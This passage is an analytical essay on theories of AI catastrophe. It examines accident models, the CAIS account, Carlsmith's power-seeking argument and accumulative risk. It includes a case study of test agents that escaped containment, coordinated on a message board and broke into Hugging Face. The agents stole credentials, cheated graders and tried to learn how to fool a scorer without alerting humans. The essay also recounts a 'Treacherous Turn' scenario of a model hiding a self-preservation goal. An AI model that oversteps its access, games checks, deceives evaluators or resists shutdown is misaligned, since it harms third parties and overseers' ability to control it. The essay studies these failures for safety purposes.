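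The table assumes that the yearly chance never changes and that the years are independent. Hendrycks and Mazeika call their own similar assumption simplistic. These assumptions might suit asteroid impacts, but they do not suit AI, because companies release more capable models every few months and people keep giving them more to do.

Suppose the yearly chance of the event starts at 0.1 percent, or three nines of safety, and doubles every year. A constant chance of 0.1 percent would suggest a wait of 1,000 years, but with the doubling, the chance of getting through even ten years is only 28 percent. If the chance instead starts at 1 percent, or two nines, and safety research halves it every year, the world is far safer, with a 98 percent chance that the event never happens.

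The years may also not be independent. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, and nobody knows which. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of getting through a century is 53 percent instead of 37, because if the lower figure is right, all hundred years are fairly safe. A hidden flaw in a widely used model would link years in this way, since it would be either present or absent for as long as the model is in use.

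### Tail events and black swans

These calculations require a probability, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate one. The Textbook treats this as a general problem with tail events, which are rare, have very large effects, and occur in long-tailed distributions. Wealth has such a distribution, so adding the richest person in the world to a crowd could multiply its average wealth many times over, whereas adding the tallest would barely change its average height. When damage is distributed like wealth, a few events account for most of it, and the total is hard to estimate from years of ordinary experience.

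Hendrycks illustrates the difficulty with a lottery in which a player has a 99.9 percent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000. The expected result is a gain of about $4.99 per play:

0.999 × 15 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 4.985.

If the chance of losing is 0.3 percent instead, the expected result is a loss of about $15.05. The two games look almost identical to someone who plays a few dozen times. The game is worth playing only if the chance of losing is below 0.15 percent. By the rule of thumb for clean records (3/*n* after *n* trials), a player would need about 2,000 plays without a loss to be 95 percent confident of that. Humanity cannot run that many trials of a technology when a single failure could be ruinous.

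A black swan is a tail event that most people could not have predicted. Europeans thought all swans were white until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. Another of Hendrycks's examples is a turkey whose keepers feed and shelter it every day until they take it to the slaughterhouse. Everything in the turkey's experience suggested that it was safe. A large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people there expect one eventually.

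Whether something is a black swan therefore depends on who is surprised. The Textbook counts COVID-19 as one, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years. This definition is loose but practical, since it means people can make some black swans predictable by rehearsing strange scenarios, scanning for future threats, or hiring a red team to attack the system.

Hendrycks suggests that a system may produce rare, extreme events if one part can rapidly affect many others, if a single event can set off a cascade, or if the system is too new for its rare failures to have appeared. These signs overlap with Perrow's idea of tight coupling, and AI agents that made many of society's decisions and dealt constantly with one another would show all of them. He concludes that waiting for more information is a mistake in such cases, because most new observations will come from ordinary days and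 will not show how bad the worst day could be.

This is a good argument for taking precautions early, but much weaker evidence that an AI accident could end civilization. Long tails can have limits: earthquakes vary enormously in size, but the length of a fault limits how much energy an earthquake can release, and no earthquake could kill everyone. Finding the corresponding limit for AI accidents requires an explanation of how one would grow, which statistics about small accidents cannot provide.

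The Textbook also warns that precise risk estimates overstate what scientists know when black swans are possible. If so, nobody can calculate how many nines of reliability a whole civilization has.

### What supplies the scale

Hendrycks and colleagues describe four ways a mistake with AI might lead to disaster. They place three under organizational risk and the fourth under AI races.

| Route | What goes wrong | What could make it a catastrophe |
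|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward | A coding error trains a model towards the wrong goal | A far more capable AI that pursues the goal |
| Leaked model | A company loses control of a model file | Copying, followed by misuse |
| Dangerous-capability research | A deliberately harmful model turns out worse than expected | Copying and misuse, or an AI that spreads itself |
| Automated retaliation | A military system reacts to a false alarm | Weapons that are already in place |

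In the reversed-reward accident at OpenAI, a model learned overnight to write hateful text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the work, explains why the result was so bad. Training pushed the model to increase *r* − *βD*, where *r* is a reward for text that people would like, *D* measures drift away from natural language, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

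Reversing that whole expression gives −*r* + *βD*, which rewards the model for drifting and would normally produce gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty was apparently reversed twice and the reward only once, leaving −*r* − *βD*. The model therefore learned to write the worst text it could in fluent English. OpenAI wrote that collecting data, training the reward model and training the language model all at once had made the system far more complex than its separate parts, and that a bug in any component would break the whole system.

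That fits Perrow's theory fairly well, but the accident could not grow, because the model could only write text, which could offend only people who read it. A system that could plan, spend money and run code would be much more dangerous with a reversed goal. The scale of the harm would then come mostly from the AI's ability to pursue that goal, which the Overview covers under rogue AIs.

The Overview also describes a reversal that researchers made deliberately. In 2022, they changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them new. This is a disturbing result for such a small change, but the program produced only a list, and someone would still have had to make one of the substances and use it to carry out an attack.

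Unlike a cloud of gas, which thins as it spreads, a leaked model can be copied widely without becoming less capable, and the company cannot recall the copies. A copy harms nobody until a person uses it or the model can act on its own. Suppose that each person with a copy has a one in 100,000 chance per year of attempting a mass attack with it. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 0.1 percent. With 10,000, the chance is about 10 percent, and with a million, an attempt is almost certain.

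In the risk equation, the leak greatly increases exposure, but the hazard still comes from attackers. The largest models also need expensive computers, which limits how many people could run a stolen copy, at least until the hardware gets cheaper or someone shrinks the model.

CAIS compares dangerous-capability research in AI to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. AI researchers might train a model to be harmful to find out what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that future models might be much more harmful than the researchers expected, and say such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures and oversight.

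The comparison with viruses rests on an unsupported assumption that a harmful model would spread by itself. An escaped virus spreads without anyone intending it to, but a harmful model stays where it is unless somebody steals it or it can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. After a theft, the scale of the harm would come from copying and misuse, while a model that spread itself would turn the accident into a case of rogue AI.

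The Overview gives an example in its discussion of military competition, where leaders estimate that using AI to automate bioweapons research carries a 10 percent chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. A laboratory mistake could cause such a leak without a thief or an AI with goals of its own, and the pathogen could turn that mistake into a catastrophe.

Automated retaliation could turn a false alarm into a war. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report it. A rare technical malfunction had caused the alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues think a nuclear counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had reported it, and that an AI in his place might have started a war.

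*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives two reasons to take seriously the risk that automated retaliation could turn an accident into a war. In 2014, a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and there were suggestions that it might one day strike back without human involvement. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that about a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared in minutes. If rival armed forces automated their responses, a single error could start a similar spiral of attacks. The stock market soon recovered, but missile strikes could not be undone.

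In a "flash war" of this kind, the programs might do exactly what their designers told them to. The destructive power comes from weapons people built long before, and AI removes the minutes someone like Petrov would need to question the alarm.

### Whether an organizational accident is enough

The argument that an organization could cause a catastrophe by itself rests partly on how fast an accident could escalate, as in a flash war, and partly on how widely a model can be copied, even if no one steals it. A company may run a million copies of one model for hospitals, banks and power companies, all with the same flaws. If an unusual event triggers one of those flaws, every customer may have trouble at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure on the scale of a whole economy. Backups may not help, because they may be copies of the same model.

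Shared infrastructure makes this worse, because each service depends on the others. A hospital can manage for a while without its bank, but not if it also loses electricity and telephones. The Overview mentions Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went undetected for years in OpenSSL, a widely used security program. The flaw caused harm only when someone exploited it, but it shows that many organizations can depend on one piece of software without noticing its weaknesses.

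Before the first nuclear test, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, thought the calculation was probably wrong, but his team kept debating it until the day of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the story to show why safety culture matters. It also shows that to destroy humanity, an accident would have to start a process that keeps growing after the mistake, such as a chain reaction in the air.

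The argument against an accident growing into a catastrophe is that most accidents do not adapt to overcome efforts to contain them. A power failure, for example, does not spread by targeting the generators that still work. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that oil spills and nuclear contamination do not resist containment, while an AI with goals opposed to people's would. When Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015, more than 200,000 people lost electricity, but only for several hours. A faulty model in every power company could do far more damage, and many people might die, but engineers could switch it off and restore the old controls.

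This reply holds only if the old controls still exist and somebody knows how to use them. If people depend on AI systems for long enough, they may lose the skills and equipment to manage without them. The Overview advises against using AI where shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, such as in critical infrastructure. This advice is a sensible way to preserve the ability to cope, but companies will find it hard to follow once the systems are cheaper and better than the staff they replaced.

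"Treacherous Turn", the Overview's story about a rogue AI, depends on this problem. A company tests its model carefully and retrains it whenever it fails, but the model learns to pass the tests while keeping a goal of preserving itself. After its release, the model behaves well until so many people rely on it that turning it off would be ruinously expensive. It then protects its hardware and starts to pursue its own goals.

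An accident investigator would call the release an organizational accident because nobody intended the harm and the company's tests failed to find the problem. The Overview classifies the story under rogue AIs because the danger comes from the system's own goals. Both descriptions are reasonable, so whether a disaster happened "without help from another category" depends partly on whether one classifies it by the mistake that allowed it or by what made it so large.

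Organizational failure can probably cause a catastrophe without a malicious user or a rogue AI, but only if the organization controls something that can spread or escalate by itself, such as a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal, or if much of society depends on its systems. The two clearest examples, automated retaliation after a false alarm and a leaked pathogen, are in the Overview's chapter on AI races. Competition explains why a military would take such risks, but the false alarm and the leak are accidents of the kind safety engineers study. CAIS could have made a stronger case for organizational risk by including both examples in the chapter on that subject.

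An accident could less easily grow into an existential catastrophe, which would have to leave no group of survivors able to rebuild. Even a nuclear war might not do that. To explain how losses that large could happen, CAIS relies mainly on engineered pandemics, permanent totalitarian rule, human dependence on AI, and rogue AIs, mechanisms that do not come from accident research.

Preventing accidents may still matter a great deal even if they rarely supply the scale. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of leaking a model, a leak has a 10 percent chance of leading to a mass attack, and such an attack has a 1 percent chance of being unrecoverable. The total risk by this route is

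0.10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

Halving the chance that a model leaks halves the total risk, just as halving the number of attackers would. The reduction is smaller if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, so one company's precautions help less when its competitors are careless.

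## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 examined with the four models

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when the agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Without being told to, the agents entered its production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. The accident did little harm compared with any disaster Perrow or Reason wrote about, but it is unusually well documented, which makes it useful for comparing what the four models explain.

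Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied only what the agents did and wrote, not OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. So outsiders have checked the account of the agents' conduct, but most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI.

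The outside check also has a weakness. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the researchers.

### What happened

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without free access to the internet, but the containment failed, and the agents were able to exchange messages and reach outside systems.

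About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating its own agents only after an alert on 19 July. The next day it found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and notified Hugging Face.

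### Unforeseen interactions and the speed of the attack

OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three: some of the tasks were impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. This combination is close to Perrow's description of a normal accident. An impossible task would normally only waste some computing time.

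OpenAI's figures support the idea that these conditions worked together. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

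The claim that nobody could have foreseen the combination is harder to defend. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May, after OpenAI accidentally gave some of them tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a smaller version of the accident had already happened, so Perrow's theory explains the events in May better than the intrusion in July.

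The attack spread quickly among the agents. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. By that afternoon, most messages on the board were about the attack.

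The agents were tightly coupled to one another by Perrow's standards, but the system as a whole still had some slack. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and first got data out of Hugging Face about three days later. Stopping the test in between would have prevented the attack and lost some results, but OpenAI's staff didn't know anything was wrong.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble.

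| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
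| 4–5 July | Agent traffic knocked out a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, fixed the known flaw and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes this as a failure to act on several warnings. California's attorney general goes further and argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

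A table like this one encourages hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. The table leaves out every alert from those weeks that came to nothing, and OpenAI gives no count of them. It is fairer to judge the staff by what they knew on each date. On 27 June they knew that a hacking test had produced some hacking, which is easy to dismiss. By 6 July they knew of an administrator-level break-in to a real company service. Restarting the tests a day later looks like a mistake even without knowing what happened to Hugging Face, although this is a judgement that neither report makes.

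Research on high-reliability organizations suggests two things that went wrong. First, the on-call staff in June seem to have needed a reason to stop, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier may halt flight operations on a suspicion. Second, information did not reach the people making decisions. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They fixed the flaw in the service without learning what the agents had been using it for.

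The July outage was also a near miss that could be mistaken for good news, because an alert went off, responders found the intruders and engineers fixed the vulnerability.

### Defences with a shared weakness

OpenAI had several defences on paper. It separated the agents from one another, restricted their internet access and monitored its network. Its products also use filters, instructions to the model and a second model that reviews risky actions.

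The two layers of protection, separation between agents and the barrier to the internet, both depended on one service that every agent could use to fetch software. Many workloads also used the same login. Once agents had learned to misuse the service, they could use it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. This is a common-cause failure, and the facts behind it come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI now wants overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

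The product safeguards were missing for a different reason. Nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter is blocking it from hacking. In Reason's terms, the missing safeguards were a latent condition. OpenAI says that in later experiments, its standard product set-up could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If that is right, the models were most dangerous during testing. A test that removes these safeguards needs stronger containment than a product does, to make up for their absence.

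Hugging Face was the defence that worked, though late. It had its own staff and tools, so it did not share OpenAI's blind spots, and it noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Luck may also have helped. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, and METR doesn't know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so its quick end is weak evidence that anyone could contain another one.

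The Swiss cheese model fits what happened after the repair less well. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online on 6 July with the known hole closed, and by 8 July agents had found another way out. In Reason's model, holes in the slices open and close, but the model doesn't include anything that searches for them.

### Three wrong models of the process

A systems-theoretic analysis starts from a constraint, which in this case is that agents under test must not affect anything outside the test. Leveson would then ask what each controller believed about the system.

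In early July, OpenAI's leaders seem to have believed that the problem was a faulty service and that they could safely resume the tests once engineers had repaired it. In STPA's terms, restarting the tests was a command given in circumstances where it caused harm. The leaders lacked feedback about the agents, which would probably keep looking for a way out of an impossible task whatever happened to the service. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

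The training process was also a controller, and its feedback was worse because the automated graders could check whether an answer was right but could not detect that the agent had cheated to get it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received full credit, so training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that drove the attack and found that such cheating, and attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system, had increased as training went on.

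The test's scoring had a related flaw. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined it, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing an article in Fortune. An agent that admitted failure got the same mark as one caught cheating, so an agent with an impossible task could not lower its mark by trying to cheat.

The third wrong model was the agents' belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They had concluded this from the research paper on ExploitGym, but METR understands that OpenAI never used such a check. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks within the first four hours. Much of the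 attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how to fool the check they expected. If they had simply submitted their answers, the result would probably have been false test scores for OpenAI and no break-in.

The levels above the company had little information either. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding more information from the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had reported only 27 cases publicly, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If these figures are accurate, the public had heard about roughly a third of the cases. No court has tested the claims, and the larger figure is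 not a count of successful attacks.

### Whether the 2026 breaches had a common cause

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real organizations. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Decoder adds that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

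There is little evidence that a mistake by an outside tester shared by several companies explains their breaches. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym tests itself. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents could still have involved a similar mistake in how each test was set up.

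A shared training method is a more plausible common cause. Companies reward agents for results across tens of thousands of exercises, which people cannot check one by one. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This experiment is better evidence than a list of incidents because Anthropic changed the training and then observed different behaviour.

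It does not show how many of the real breaches began this way. A misconfigured test can let a badly trained model out, and a breach may require both faults. The number of known incidents also rose partly because companies reviewed their records after July, so the increase is weak evidence of whether agents were getting worse.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked the test completely by the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. For those six days OpenAI evidently did not know where all copies of the models were running, which a company needs to know in order to stop a model.

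OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic, which had suspended its riskier training, also halted its external cyber evaluations.

The most important change in OpenAI's plan is that it now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This is close to the rule on an aircraft carrier and the opposite of the advice given on 27 June. Programs now monitor agents' written reasoning in more of OpenAI's training and testing, and they page staff at any hour about the most serious cases. OpenAI also promised to specify who may stop a run, and to build a system that stops one automatically if nobody answers.

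OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but easy to make now that the company knows what to look for, and an alert was not enough in June.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection seems to have been much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find evidence that its agents were involved. If the allegation is true, though, OpenAI still did not stop the run as quickly as its own target required.

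OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. These costly decisions count against the idea that a company in a race can never slow down.

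### The agents' own conduct

The four models explain fairly well why nobody stopped the attack. They say much less about why hundreds of agents joined it.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers online, an explanation Fortune (2026) also gave in July. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Its AI-assisted analysis covered 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. The difference matters because an agent that steals an answer is taking a shortcut, while one that studies the scorer is learning how to deceive it.

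The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behavior, but this text clearly shows that the agents were aware of the relevant rule.

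Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance fits only partly. NASA's engineers and managers came to believe that the eroding seals were acceptable, whereas many agents continued while describing their own actions as out of bounds. The agents are more like her amoral calculators, except that some had nothing to gain for themselves.

The agents' silence counts against Dietterich's proposal that people and AI systems should form a single high-reliability organization in which the AI systems help raise the alarm. The agents were closest to the work and saw everything first, yet METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

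STAMP comes closest to covering this, since an analyst can treat an agent as a controller with its own goal and the reward as a control with poor feedback. An analyst using it would have identified the reward as a danger, but would not have predicted that a model rewarded for small cheats in training would join a large, coordinated attack on another company. Predicting that requires knowing how behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another, which is a question for alignment research.

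## Whether the synthesis is a distinct theory of catastrophe

CAIS's account of catastrophe has two parts, one from accident research and one from alignment research, as did the explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Hendrycks and colleagues regard only rogue AI as unique to AI, so by their description the part from safety engineering is not specific to AI.

A general account of accidents could still become a distinct theory of AI catastrophe if somebody worked out what is particular to AI. Epidemiologists similarly use the same equations for measles and influenza, but they also know much that is specific to measles, such as how many people one patient infects and how long immunity lasts.

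A distinct theory of catastrophe should describe a mechanism that leads from ordinary work to disaster, state the conditions under which that mechanism operates, and explain how the harm becomes so large. It should also make falsifiable predictions, and its remedies should depend on the theory, so that someone who rejected it would have less reason to adopt them.

### How the CAIS account does on each

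CAIS takes several mechanisms from other industries and applies them to AI with little change: small faults combine, several defences fail for one reason, managers act on a mistaken picture of the system, and standards slip a little at a time. CAIS adds a sequence that connects several of these mechanisms, in which a race leads to a leaked model and then to an attack. Game theory explains why a company would spend less on security, and accident research explains the leak, but neither covers the whole sequence. However, Hendrycks and colleagues give this sequence only to illustrate how risks can connect, and they do not say how often one step leads to the next or what would interrupt it.

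The account does worse on conditions, because the Overview keeps Perrow's complexity but leaves tight coupling out of its argument. A reader could put together a better set from CAIS's own examples. An accident inside an organization might become a catastrophe if:

- the organization controls something that can spread or escalate after the first mistake;
- its defences share a weakness;
- people cannot return to an older way of working in time.

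These conditions exclude many uses of AI. A company whose software reads X-rays could harm many patients, but hospitals that still employ radiologists could switch it off and keep working without it. A military whose software answers attacks within seconds might meet all three conditions. With these conditions, the account would be about particular uses of AI, and researchers could check it against cases. CAIS never states its account this way, though its texts could support such a theory.

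Accident research does not explain the pathogens, weapons, attackers or AI goals that make the losses in the account's examples so large, so the account mostly borrows its explanation of scale from other fields.

CAIS's prediction that AI companies will have accidents has come true, but it was always likely to. A stronger test would compare companies whose models are equally capable. If organizations matter as much as CAIS thinks, companies that shorten their tests before a deadline should have more serious incidents than those that do not. If capability predicted incidents and company conduct made no difference, that would count against the organizational part of the account. This comparison requires incident records, which companies mostly keep private.

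The remedies are the best part of the account, but most of them would be sensible even if no AI accident could kill more than a hundred people, because any hazardous industry benefits from audits, response plans and staff who report mistakes. The prospect of catastrophe changes the advice in only a few places. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to argue for the safety of a system before they train it, because training may create hazards. They also warn that the practices of high-reliability organizations are not a panacea and that AI companies will have to go beyond them, but they say much less about how.

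For rogue AI, the Center for AI Safety proposes a different kind of remedy. It calls for research into making models honest, finding hidden functions inside them, and stopping an AI from exploiting flaws in another AI that supervises it. It says that controlling AI needs a greater proportion of technical effort than the other three problems. The remedies therefore split the same way the explanations do, and a company could adopt either set without accepting the reasons for the other.

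### The argument from power-seeking

The most developed rival explanation has no need of an organizational accident in Perrow's sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six steps. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His argument is that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. These systems will also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
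2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
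6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith gave the first a probability of about 65 percent and the whole argument about 5 percent, which implies about an 8 percent chance that the other five all hold if the first does. In 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. He called the original estimate highly unstable, but critics can at least see from the steps which claims to test. If companies built many such systems and years passed without anything like a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking, the fourth step would look weak.

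The argument uses a claim about planning to explain how large the harm could be. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them and to resist people who try to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, where the damage is "passive". An AI that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a problem with this kind of AI before it became existential.

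Carlsmith's point is a serious challenge to the accident account. CAIS has a partial answer, since some harm is done before anyone can correct it, and people may leave a problem alone because they depend on the system that causes it. This answer works better for catastrophes than for extinction. Carlsmith's point still holds for most failures that safety engineers study, because an ordinary fault does not get better at avoiding repair.

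Carlsmith's argument must also explain why anyone would release a dangerous system. People may not use a technology that is hard to make safe, just as they would stop flying if planes kept crashing. Carlsmith answers that the people who decide may misjudge the system. Their beliefs depend on how hard they look for problems, how closely their tests resemble real use, what they have learned from earlier failures, and whether the system deceives them. They may also release it because they expect to contain any trouble or fear that a competitor will go first. Except for deception by the system, these factors resemble the topics studied in research on high-reliability organizations.

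The two explanations therefore cover different steps. Accident research can explain why a careful company releases a system it should have kept back, and power-seeking can explain why the company could not take it back afterwards. CAIS's texts contain both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their discussion of power-seeking draws heavily on a version of Carlsmith's argument. They reduced it to three premises, roughly his second, third and fourth, and concluded that power-seeking AI could take power away from humanity. They did not keep his fifth as a separate premise, which is a strange omission because it takes the argument from a very expensive disaster to the permanent end of human control.

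### Harm without a mistake, and harm that accumulates

Other writers think a catastrophe might happen without a rogue AI or an accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to sorting the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, because both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a machine malfunctions or somebody misuses it. They proposed a structural perspective, which means studying how AI changes the situation people are in and how that situation changes what people do with AI.

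Nuclear deterrence shows the difference. It depends partly on each side's confidence that some of its missiles would survive a first strike. Suppose that better sensors and image recognition let one country find its rival's hidden launchers. The software works as its designers intended, and nobody has used it to attack anyone. But the rival now has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses the missiles. The risk of war has risen without any failure for an accident investigator to examine.

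CAIS has a category for "environmental" or "structural" causes, but uses it mostly for competition. The sensor example also involves rivalry, but not a race to build AI or a decision to cut corners. A regulation requiring every developer to test more thoroughly would not help, because the danger comes from a system that passes its tests. The structural risk perspective covers this type of case better than the other accounts do. But it is more a reminder to look for such cases than a theory, because almost any technology changes people's incentives and the perspective alone does not indicate which changes could be disastrous.

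Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more specific account of slow damage. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do. Regional conflicts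 grow into larger wars.

When a society loses resilience, it is more likely to face a new crisis before it has recovered from the last one, even if crises become no more frequent or severe. Suppose major crises arrive at random, once every ten years on average. If society needs one year to recover from each, the chance that the next arrives before it has recovered is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 percent. If recovery takes five years, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. An investigator who studied each crisis separately would miss this increase, because the crises themselves have not changed.

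The accumulative hypothesis resembles CAIS's idea that a whole civilization could drift into disaster, and it has the same weakness. Kasirzadeh relies on critical thresholds but leaves their values to other work, so it is unclear what would count as approaching one. One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why nobody could rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic.

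She proposes to develop the hypothesis with computer simulations and a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, since a decisive catastrophe would leave no time for gradual monitoring. This approach is more useful than CAIS's general preference for broad measures because it assigns different institutions to different kinds of danger.

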